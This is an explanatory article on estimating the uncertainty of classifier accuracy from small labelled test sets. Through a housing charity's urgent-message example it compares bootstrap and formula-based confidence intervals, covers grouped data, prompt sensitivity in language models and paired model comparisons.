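# Uncertainty in accuracy estimates from small labelled test sets, and how percentile resampling shows it

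## Accuracy on a small test set and why it varies

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Its accuracy is the share of cases it sorts correctly. Nobody can check every case a classifier will meet, so people measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Labels are expensive because a person must read and label each example, and many test sets hold only a few hundred. A score on so few examples can differ by several percentage points from the classifier's accuracy in use. That gap matters most to someone choosing between two classifiers with similar scores, such as a simple model trained on a few hundred labelled examples and a large commercial language model that needs only written instructions. Resampling, which means drawing many samples and looking at the spread of their scores, is one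 way to estimate how large the gap might be.

### Observed and true accuracy

Suppose a housing charity receives tens of thousands of messages a year and uses a program that marks each one urgent or not urgent. The program's true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole population of cases it is meant for, is 80%, but the charity doesn't know this. To estimate it, the charity picks 100 messages at random, labels them by hand, and finds that the program got 84 right, an observed accuracy of 84%. Another random 100 might give 77%, even though the program hasn't changed.

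*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. True accuracy here means accuracy over the wider population. Estimates of it are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were chosen. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced that work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

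The simplest model of the charity's test treats each message as a toss of a weighted coin. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set holds $n$ examples drawn independently, the chance of exactly $k$ right answers is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This is the binomial distribution. Each example adds 1 or 0 to the count of right answers, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the count has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ to get an accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between observed and true accuracy:

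$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the charity's program $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, and the standard error is 0.4 divided by the square root of $n$.

| Test examples | Standard error | Two standard errors either side of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 78% to 82% |

Roughly 95% of observed accuracies fall within the range in the last column. Each row has four times as many labels as the row above it and half the uncertainty. If the charity pays for 300 more labels, the uncertainty falls from 4 points to 2, and halving it again requires another 1,200 labels. Even with 100 examples, there is only about a one in ten chance that the observed accuracy is exactly the true 80%.

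The standard error also depends on $p$. With 100 examples, it is 5 percentage points for a classifier that is right half the time and 2.2 percentage points for one that is right 95% of the time.

The "two standard errors" rule assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which fits badly when there are few errors. In the 25-example row, the exact binomial calculation puts about 95% of scores between 64% and 92%, so the top of the range in the table is too high. Raschka's tutorial on confidence intervals for classifiers applies the bell-curve formula to 23 test examples and gets an upper limit of 104%. *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II* (Martin and Hirschberg, 1996) gives the rule of thumb that the approximation is safe once $np(1-p)$ reaches 10. A classifier with 80% accuracy needs 63 test examples to reach that threshold, and one with 95% accuracy needs 211. Test sets of 200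 or fewer were the norm in machine learning at the time, so error bars were least reliable for the most accurate classifiers.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, resampled the data on three classification tasks and found that the spread in accuracy matched the coin-toss model's prediction reasonably well. The assumption most likely to fail is that the messages are independent. If ten of the charity's 100 messages come from one tenant about one leak, the program will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong, so the test set holds fewer than 100 separate pieces of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example from a reading test with many questions on each passage, where the ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the one that allowed for the grouping was 1.34. The formula also covers only chance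 variation between samples from one population, not change over time, so a test set of January's messages may be a poor guide to accuracy on July's.

### What else moves the score

The random choice of test examples is one of several sources of variation in measured accuracy. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists three others. The first is the choice of training data, because a learning program builds a different classifier from a different sample. For some programs, such as those that build decision trees, adding or deleting a few examples can change the classifier a great deal. The second is the randomness in many learning programs. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights, so training it again on the same data can produce a different classifier. The third is wrong labels in the test set. If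 people mislabel 3% of the test examples at random, no classifier can get its error rate below 3%.

Bouthillier and colleagues changed one source of variation at a time on five tasks, mostly with 200 repetitions. Resampling the data moved the score most. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and the search for good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) added about as much as the starting weights. Their resampling changed training and test examples together, though, and their tasks had thousands of training examples. The good fit of the binomial model suggests that most of this data effect came from the test set. With 200 training examples, each one affects the model far more, so the share due to training data is probably larger.

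A language model introduces two different sources of variation, the instruction it is given and the randomness in its answers. In zero-shot classification, the model labels messages without any training on the task. Someone writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the model replies with a label. The model normally picks each piece of its answer by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same message can therefore be labelled "urgent" in one run and "not urgent" in the next.

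Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question many times shrinks only the second part. In Miller's invented example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, the second part makes up two thirds of the variance, so repetition would help a lot. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller share. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found that about 80% of the problems came out the same way every time, all passes or all failures. For the median model, randomness in the answers accounted for about a quarter of the variance of a single run, and endless repetition would have narrowed the error bars by at most 14%. They used a fairly low temperature, and a task full of borderline cases would probably be closer to Miller's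 example. Still, for most purposes a new labelled example helps more than a second answer to an old one.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this randomness. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Different texts can still give the same label, and according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the remaining variation occurs in the few items where the model gives two options almost equal probability. The total effect on a score is often small. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point across three runs at ordinary temperatures, although the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one benchmark.

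The wording of the prompt can matter much more. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had GPT-4o mini use each one to sort the same 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, at temperature zero. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. The standard deviation across prompts was 6.8 points, while the binomial standard error for 500 examples is about 2 points at these accuracies. Accuracy varied much less across prompts when the task was rating the truth of political statements. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found an even larger effect from layout alone. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered the accuracy of five small open models by 6 to 47 points on news topics and film-review sentiment.

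These are small models. Stronger ones may well be steadier, but their answers can still change with the wording of the prompt. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) found instability across wordings in a group of models that included GPT-5.2. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether work tasks are exposed to automation, and three rewordings of the prompt reversed between 11% and 16% of the yes-or-no labels.

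Variation between prompts differs in kind from variation between test samples. A model with a fixed prompt is one classifier with its own true accuracy, and rewording the prompt makes another classifier. Labelling more test examples gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their true accuracies but doesn't reduce that difference. An error bar computed for one prompt therefore doesn't show how accurate the model would be with another.

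Zero-shot and small-data classifiers differ most sharply in their use of training data. A zero-shot model learns from none of the user's labels, so it has no training-set variation on the task. Two charities that use the same model and prompt have the same classifier, apart from some randomness in its answers. A small-data classifier, trained on tens to hundreds of labelled examples, has both training-set and test-set variation. If each charity trains one on its own 200 messages, the two classifiers differ in true accuracy, and each charity estimates its own classifier's accuracy from a limited test set. The difference between the two methods is smaller when people try a dozen prompts on labelled examples and keep the best, because those labels then partly serve as training data.

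### Percentile ranges, confidence intervals and two ways to resample

Percentiles describe the spread of a large set of scores. The 5th percentile is the score with 5% of the scores at or below it, and the 95th is the score with 95% at or below it. A percentile range is the interval between two percentiles. If the charity could label a fresh set of 100 messages thousands of times, the 5th percentile of its observed accuracies would be 73% and the 95th would be 86%. Drawing more samples of 100 makes those two figures steadier, but only larger samples narrow the range between them.

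A confidence interval is a range calculated from one sample, without knowing the true value, using a method meant to capture that value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval actually contains the true value. If the charity's sample gives 74%, the standard formula yields an interval from about 65% to 83%, which contains the true 80%. If the sample gives 70% instead, the interval is 61% to 79%, which misses it. A 95% method is expected to miss occasionally, even when used correctly.

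Coverage is therefore a property of the method and cannot be determined from a single interval, as André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. To measure coverage, they needed to know the true values, so they fitted distributions to real results, treated those distributions as the truth, and drew 10,000 samples from each. They also found that an interval 10 percentage points wide typically requires about 250 test cases for a classifier. The binomial formula gives nearly the same number for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

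Two different procedures produce percentile ranges that look identical on a chart. One of them, the percentile bootstrap, needs a single labelled sample. It draws many new samples from that sample with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all, and takes an interval from the percentiles of their scores. Raschka presents it as a workaround for the lack of an infinite pool of test sets. Anyone with 200 labels can use it to estimate how far the accuracy observed on those 200 might be from the true accuracy.

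Repeated sampling from a pool needs far more labels than the sample size under study. For example, someone with 20,000 labelled messages draws 200, records a score, and does this a thousand times. The scores show how often people with only 200 labels each would get an unusually high or low result. Dietterich described a version for learning programs in 1998 and remarked that the question had received little attention. In his version, a large dataset is split into one test set and several separate training sets of the same size, and the program learns from each training set in turn.

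The meaning of the resulting range depends on which examples the researcher redraws. Redrawing test sets for a finished classifier shows only test-set variation. Redrawing training sets and scoring each new classifier on one large test set shows almost only training-set variation, so the range describes the training method rather than any particular classifier. Bootstrapping the test set cannot show training-set variation because the classifier stays fixed.

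The pool also has to be much larger than the samples. Draws of 400 from a pool of 500 share most of their examples, and this overlap makes their scores similar. If each draw is without replacement, the spread is only about 45% of what separate samples of 400 from the full population would show. A percentile range that narrows as the samples grow may therefore reflect better precision, or only more overlap between the draws.

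## One classifier on 200 labels: the percentile bootstrap

Suppose a charity has paid for labels on 200 randomly chosen messages. It runs a language model once on those messages with a fixed prompt, and the model labels 164 correctly, for an observed accuracy of 82%. The true accuracy could be several percentage points higher or lower. Because the charity has no larger labelled pool to draw from, it can estimate this uncertainty with the percentile bootstrap, which resamples the 200 results it already has.

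### Resampling the 200 answers

The charity writes down a 1 for each message the model got right and a 0 for each one it got wrong, which gives 164 ones and 36 zeros. A computer then works through four steps:

1. Draw 200 entries from the list at random, putting each entry back before the next draw.
2. Record the share of ones among the 200 drawn entries.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 10,000 scores.
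4. Sort the scores and read off the 250th and the 9,750th.

Each entry goes back after it is drawn, so an average resample leaves out about 73 of the 200 messages and repeats others. One resample might hold 158 ones, a score of 79%, and the next 167, a score of 83.5%. Nearly 60% of the scores lie between 80% and 84%. In sorted order, the 250th score is 76.5% and the 9,750th is 87%, so the 95% percentile bootstrap interval runs from 76.5% to 87%. The computer reuses the recorded answers, so the charity pays for no new labels or model calls.

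The bootstrap treats the charity's one sample as if it were the whole population of messages. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle and warns that the resampled scores cluster around the observed 82%, whatever the true accuracy is. If the 200 messages happened to be easy to classify, every resample consists of easy messages too, and more resampling won't correct the estimate. The charity can use the spread of the resampled scores to estimate the uncertainty in the 82%, but their average gives no new information about the true accuracy.

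Hesterberg also recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, because the computation is quick and two people with the same data should get the same answer. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 were enough for a confidence interval. With 1,000 resamples of the charity's data, the lower end of the interval comes out at 76% or 77% instead of 76.5% about three times in ten, which almost never happens with 10,000.

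### The same interval from a formula

For accuracy, the charity could have skipped the simulation. Each draw picks a one with probability 164/200, and the 200 draws are independent of each other. The number of ones in a resample therefore follows the binomial distribution exactly, with the observed accuracy as its parameter:

$$\Pr(k\text{ ones})=\binom{200}{k}(0.82)^k(0.18)^{200-k}.$$

Adding up these probabilities gives about a 2% chance of 152 ones or fewer and a 3% chance of 153 or fewer. The 2.5th percentile is therefore 153 ones, or 76.5%. A spreadsheet can do this calculation, and drawing resamples at random instead would only add a little noise.

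The standard deviation of the resampled scores also has a formula. It is the binomial standard error with the observed accuracy standing in for the true one, here 2.7 points. Going 1.96 of these standard errors either side of the observed accuracy gives the interval in most textbooks, which statisticians call the Wald interval:

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of test examples, and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers the middle 95% of a bell curve. For 164 correct out of 200, the formula gives an interval of 76.7% to 87.3%, within a third of a percentage point of the bootstrap interval at both ends. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the result, because both methods calculate the spread as if the true accuracy were 82%.

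The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, drops that pretence. It goes through the possible true accuracies one at a time and keeps each one that puts the observed 82% within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the candidate and not from the observation. A classifier with a true accuracy of 76.1% has a standard error of 3.0 points on 200 examples, so an observed 82% is only just within its reach. For a true accuracy of 86.7% the standard error is only 2.4 points, and 82% is again just within reach. Solving for these two limits gives

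$$\frac{n\hat p+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

The charity's interval is 76.1% to 86.7%. It extends 5.9 points below the observed accuracy and 4.7 above, because a weaker classifier is more likely to score this high by luck than a stronger one is to score this low by bad luck. Since $z^2$ is almost 4, the first term is the accuracy the charity would have seen with about four more examples, half of them right and half wrong.

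With 200 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the choice between these formulas matters very little. If the true accuracy is 82%, the Wald interval contains it in about 94% of repeated studies and the Wilson interval in just under 95%.

### Where simulation is useful

Accuracy can hide the errors the charity cares about most. Say 50 of the 200 messages are urgent. The model finds 35 of them, misses 15, and wrongly marks 21 others as urgent, so it still gets 164 right. Its recall, the share of urgent messages that it finds, is 70%. Its precision, the share of messages marked urgent that really are urgent, is 62.5%. Many researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

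$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

F1 here is 66%. Neither the Wald nor the Wilson formula applies directly, because F1 is not the share of successes in a fixed number of trials. The bootstrap needs only a small change. The computer draws whole messages, each with its hand label and the model's label, and computes F1 for each resample. The 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 76%, about twice as wide as the interval for accuracy from the same labels. F1 depends on only 71 of the messages, because it ignores the 129 that the model correctly labelled negative.

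*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) calculates an interval for F1 from a simpler share, the correct urgent labels divided by all messages that either the person or the model marked urgent. F1 always rises with this share, which is 35 out of 71 for the charity. Putting a Wilson interval around the share and converting its ends to F1 gives 55.1% to 75.5%. In the paper's simulations, the intervals built on Wilson's method had coverage between 94.9% and 95.4% even at a sample size of 25, compared with 90% to 93% for the Wald version. The bootstrap isn't strictly necessary even here, but it avoids a derivation, and the same few lines of code work for any other measure.

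### A perfect score on 20 examples

Suppose the charity had tested the model on 20 messages and the model had got them all right. The list now holds 20 ones, so every resample scores 100% and the percentile bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wald interval also has zero width, because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero. Both intervals imply that the model's accuracy is exactly 100%, but a classifier that is right 90% of the time would get all 20 right about one time in eight.

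Wilson's method still gives a sensible interval when every example is right. Its lower limit is then $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 84% for 20 examples. The Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals also work here. Agresti–Coull adds two right answers and two wrong ones, then applies the Wald formula. Clopper–Pearson takes as its lower limit the true accuracy at which a score this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and finds its upper limit in the same way, using scores this low or lower. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually a little wider than necessary.

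| Method | 164 of 200 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 76.5% to 87.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wald | 76.7% to 87.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.1% to 86.7% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 76.0% to 86.7% | 80.6% to 100% (cut off at 100%) |
| Clopper–Pearson | 76.0% to 87.1% | 83.2% to 100% |

Test sets this small are common for language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) list benchmarks with 15 mathematics problems, 75 machine-learning competitions and an average of 55 examples per task. On a 20-question test of how well models use software tools, they found that some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At 100 questions, the Wald interval's coverage was 92.5%, and the percentile bootstrap's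 was also too low. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that treats all true accuracies as equally likely before the test both did well. For 164 correct out of 200, the two match to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

The Wald interval can be too short when a classifier scores well by luck, and a perfect score is the extreme case. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% should get about 27 right on a test set of 30. If it gets 25, the Wald interval is 70% to 97%, which contains the true value. If it gets 29, the interval starts at 90.2% and misses the true value. Both scores are two answers away from 27, but the standard error is much smaller at 29. A score of 29 or 30 occurs 18% of the time. The percentile bootstrap has the same weakness because its spread also depends on the observed score.

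Hesterberg describes this link between the score and its spread, and gives two further reasons why percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. The first is that the values in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the population's. The bootstrap measures spread around the sample's average, so its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. The shortfall is 5% with 10 observations and 2.5% with 20. With 200 it is 0.25%, or about 0.03 of a point on the charity's interval.

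The second reason is that the percentile interval doesn't allow for error in the estimated spread. Classical intervals allow for it by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution when the sample is small. For an average of measurements with a bell-shaped distribution, the two effects together make a 95% interval miss the true value on each side 3.6% of the time with 20 observations and 4.8% with 10, instead of the intended 2.5%. Hesterberg notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones, and thinks they should do the opposite. The t correction doesn't apply to accuracy, because the spread of right-or-wrong answers depends only on the accuracy itself, and the main trouble for accuracy is the lucky sample.

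More labels improve coverage, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the Wald interval and found that it jumps as the number of test examples or the true accuracy changes. For a true accuracy of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 test examples and 92.8% with 98. With 100 examples, it is 95.2% for a true accuracy of 89.4% and 91.1% for 89.3%. The jumps occur because the number of right answers is a whole number. Each possible count produces one interval, and a tiny change in the true accuracy can move it into or out of the interval for a fairly likely count.

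These calculations also cast doubt on the textbook rules about when the formula is safe. Martin and Hirschberg repeated a rule of thumb that the bell-curve approximation is good once $np(1-p)$ reaches 10. A classifier that is right half the time meets that condition with 40 examples, yet the Wald interval then contains the true accuracy only 91.9% of the time. For up to 40 examples, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one that they call the Jeffreys interval. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simplest. Martin and Hirschberg had already recommended the Jeffreys interval for small test sets in 1996.

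### Anglin's simulations

Bowyer and colleagues averaged over every possible accuracy, including very low ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations for accuracies between 50% and 95%, the range that people who classify texts mostly work with. Anglin ran them because researchers often don't report uncertainty. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported precision, recall or F1 for large language models, fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

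Anglin drew samples of 10 to 250 right-or-wrong answers from populations with true accuracies from 50% to 95% and computed seven kinds of interval for each sample. The two most common, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap, did worst. When the true accuracy was 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at any sample size. At that accuracy, both methods covered the true value 66% of the time with 20 examples, and with 10 examples Wald covered it 40% of the time and the bootstrap 38%. Perfect scores explain most of the shortfall. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets 10 out of 10 about 60% of the time, and both intervals then have zero width and miss the true value. When the percentile interval missed, its lower end was usually above the true value.

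The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals covered the true value reasonably well at all these sizes. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 examples and a true value of 95%, and Agresti–Coull's never fell below 92.5%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) compared such formulas at every sample size from 1 to 100. It also recommends the adjusted ones and criticises how few introductory textbooks teach them. Anglin's default for independent texts is Agresti–Coull, because it is easy to calculate.

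Anglin adapts the idea behind Agresti–Coull for people who want to keep the bootstrap. The charity adds one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer to its list, then resamples as before, drawing 202 entries instead of 200. With 164 out of 200, this only moves the lower end of the interval from 76.5% to 76.2%. With 20 out of 20, the list now contains a wrong answer, so the resamples vary and the interval becomes 86% to 100%. In the simulations, coverage was at or above 95% for every sample size and true value. Adding two invented answers of each kind pulled the interval so far towards 50% that its upper end could fall below the true value, and coverage dropped to 25% in some cases with samples of under 50.

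F1 needs four invented messages, one for each combination of hand label and model label. Anglin tested this on simulated populations in which 10% of texts belonged to the category of interest. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was still often below 95%. The version with invented messages was almost always at 95%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, gives the common advice to use Wilson or Clopper–Pearson for accuracy but the ordinary percentile bootstrap for F1. If only 20 of the charity's 200 messages were urgent, an ordinary percentile bootstrap interval for its F1 would probably be too narrow.

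Anglin also calculated how many labels a study needs for a given precision. The table shows the number needed for a 95% Agresti–Coull interval to extend no further than the stated distance on either side.

| True value | Within 10 points | Within 7.5 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
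| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

With an accuracy around 80%, 200 labels are a little too few to estimate it to within 5 points, and the charity would need almost five times as many to get within 2.5 points. The counts in the table include only the examples used to calculate the measure, which are all the labelled messages for accuracy but only the urgent ones for recall. If the charity expects a recall of 90% and wants to know it to within 5 points, it needs 145 urgent messages. That requires 580 labels if one message in four is urgent, and 1,450 if one in ten is.

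### Medical images and averages over classes

André and colleagues tested intervals on more realistic data, and their results look more favourable to the percentile bootstrap. They used the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical image classification tasks, including eye photographs, skin images and X-rays, and compared intervals for accuracy, F1 and several other measures. For accuracy, Wilson's interval had a worthwhile advantage only up to about 25 test cases. With 10 cases, its typical coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap, but the interval was about 50 points wide, too wide to be of much use.

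The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Anglin looks at high accuracies in small samples, where formulas for proportions do best. André and colleagues report the typical result over many models and ask which method a researcher can use for many different measures. Both find the percentile bootstrap adequate for accuracy in cases like the charity's, with 200 labels and an accuracy of 82%.

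André and colleagues also compared three ways of turning the same resampled scores into an interval. One of them, the basic bootstrap, flips the percentile interval around the observed score. For the charity, the percentile interval extends 5.5 points down and 5 points up, so the basic one extends 5 down and 5.5 up, from 77% to 87.5%. By Wilson's calculation, the interval should instead extend further down than up. The basic bootstrap had the worst coverage in most settings. Hesterberg, who calls it the reverse percentile interval, had advised against using it in practice.

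The third method, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap or BCa, also takes its limits from the sorted scores, but it shifts the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles according to how many resampled scores fall below the observed one and how lopsided the data are, which is estimated by leaving out one example at a time. In Anglin's simulations it improved on the percentile interval but was still unreliable with fewer than 75 examples when the true value was 95%. It doesn't help when the observed score is perfect, because all the resampled scores are then identical and every percentile is the same. André and colleagues found that BCa often gave better coverage for F1 in small samples, but for accuracy with 10 cases its coverage was 88%, worse than the percentile method's. For medians, its coverage got worse as the sample grew. They therefore call the percentile method the most robust of the three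 and warn researchers against accepting BCa just because it is the default in the widely used software library SciPy.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The charity's model gets 70% of the urgent messages right and 86% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. The urgent messages are a quarter of the labels but produce more than four fifths of the variance in balanced accuracy. In the medical data, the percentile interval for ordinary accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 cases, while the interval for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Getting that interval down to 5 points wide typically took around 1,000 cases.

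Unequal classes also account for most of the failures, meaning combinations of model and task with unusually poor coverage. With 50 test cases, all the failures for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy came from datasets with unequal classes. If a sample contains only three examples of a rare disease, computing the interval from the percentiles in a different way cannot make up for the lack of data.

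### Several texts from one author

All the intervals so far assume independent examples, and André and colleagues left the case of several images from one patient to a separate study. Suppose the charity didn't pick 200 messages at random but exported ten messages from each of 20 tenants. It then has fewer than 200 separate pieces of evidence. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the score:

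$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1).$$

$B$ is the number of texts per author, and $\rho$ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between authors. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect for the charity is 1.9, and its 200 messages carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further reduction because 20 authors give only a rough idea of how much authors differ, and this lowers the number to 92. Using 92 instead of 200 in Wilson's formula gives an interval of 72.9% to 88.5%, which is almost 16 points wide, compared with under 11 for the original interval.

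Resampling can also account for the grouping. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data were collected. A cluster bootstrap draws 20 tenants with replacement and keeps all ten messages from each tenant drawn. A hierarchical bootstrap draws tenants the same way, then redraws ten messages with replacement within each one, which adds variation and widens the interval.

Anglin compared these methods on simulated authors with an average accuracy of 90% and a $\rho$ of about 0.1, using samples of 5 to 50 authors. When each author supplied about 30 texts, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping of texts by author contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With 20 authors, the cluster bootstrap interval contained it 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap interval 94.7%, both with an invented author added to the sample. With only about three texts per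 author, the cluster bootstrap was accurate enough and gave narrower intervals than the hierarchical one. Anglin simulated only one average accuracy and one pattern of differences between authors, and gives no figures for how large $\rho$ usually is in psychological texts.

Whether the correction is needed depends on how the charity chose its messages. If it draws 200 at random from the tens of thousands it receives, the sample represents the whole collection even if a few tenants appear twice. Anglin checked this by drawing 1,200 texts at random from the full simulated collection, and the ordinary intervals had the right coverage. The correction is needed when someone picks the authors first and then takes many texts from each.

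Language-model tests have the same problem whenever several questions share a source text or a model attempts each task several times. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 15 tasks and resampled whole tasks. Wilson intervals that treated the attempts as independent were typically narrower by a factor of about 1.5. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas in which 1,200 comparisons came from 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals for four leading models by 11% to 27% and left their ranking unchanged.

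Miller handles grouped questions with a standard error that adds up the correlations within each group, which works when there are many groups. In simulations with 100 questions or fewer, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals built on this standard error still had the wrong coverage. The data-engineering study has only fifteen tasks and describes its intervals as approximate.

Labelling a few texts from each of many authors, rather than many texts from each of a few, can narrow the interval without requiring more labels. Anglin gives an example with 400 hand-labelled texts, a true value of 90% and a $\rho$ of 0.1. The interval extends 4.3 points either side with 10 texts from each author, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each.

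## Two classifiers on the same 200 labels

The charity has also trained a small classifier on older messages and runs it on the same 200 test messages. The small classifier gets 156 right (78%), while the language model got 164 right (82%). The calculations compare two finished programs, so they leave out the variation that would come from using different training data.

Whether a four-point lead means much depends on which messages each program got right, as well as how many.

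| | Small classifier right | Small classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 140 | 24 | 164 |
| Language model wrong | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The 140 messages that both programs got right and the 20 that both got wrong don't favour either one. The other 40 are discordant examples, meaning that exactly one program got each of them right. The language model got 24 of these right and the small classifier got the other 16, so the language model leads by eight right answers.

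### The paired difference

Each message scores 1 if only the language model got it right, −1 if only the small classifier did, and 0 otherwise. The average score, 8/200 or 4 percentage points, is the difference between the two accuracies. Statisticians call this a paired difference because both programs classified the same messages.

The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every discordant example has a squared score of 1 and every other message has 0, so the average square is just the share of discordant examples. With $d$ for that share, $\delta$ for the difference in accuracy and $n$ for the number of messages, the standard error is

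$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.0016}{200}}=0.0315.$$

The language model's estimated lead is 4 points, and a margin of 1.96 standard errors (6.2 points) gives an interval from −2.2 to 10.2 points. So the data are consistent with a slight lead for the small classifier or a large lead for the language model.

Someone who knew only the two accuracies would have to add their variances, as if the charity had tested each program on its own set of messages. That gives a standard error of 4.0 points and an interval of 4 points, give or take 7.8. It is too wide here because the programs share their luck. If the 200 messages happen to be easy, both scores go up, and most of that effect disappears in the subtraction. Miller writes the saving in terms of the correlation between the two sets of results:

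$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2=\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B).$$

The correlation here is 0.38, which removes 38% of the variance. To get the same precision from separate test sets, the charity would need about 320 messages for each program, or 640 labels instead of 200.

The same two accuracies could come with very different uncertainty. If the small classifier had failed on all 36 messages that the language model got wrong, plus eight more, only 4% of the messages would be discordant and the margin would be 2.7 points. If the two classifiers had never failed on the same message, 40% would be discordant and the margin would be 8.7 points. A reader given only 82% and 78% can't tell these cases apart, so reports should include the discordant counts. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever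 a report compares models.

### McNemar's test

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same examples. It uses only the discordant examples. If the two programs were equally accurate, each discordant message would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The charity's 40 discordant messages split 24 to 16. The test statistic is the lead divided by the standard deviation expected from fair tosses:

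$$z=\frac{24-16}{\sqrt{24+16}}=1.26.$$

If the programs are equally accurate, the bell curve gives a probability of 0.21, called the p-value, for a split at least this uneven in either direction. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. With 40 discordant messages, the split would have to be at least 27 to 13 to reach significance, which is an accuracy gap of 7 percentage points.

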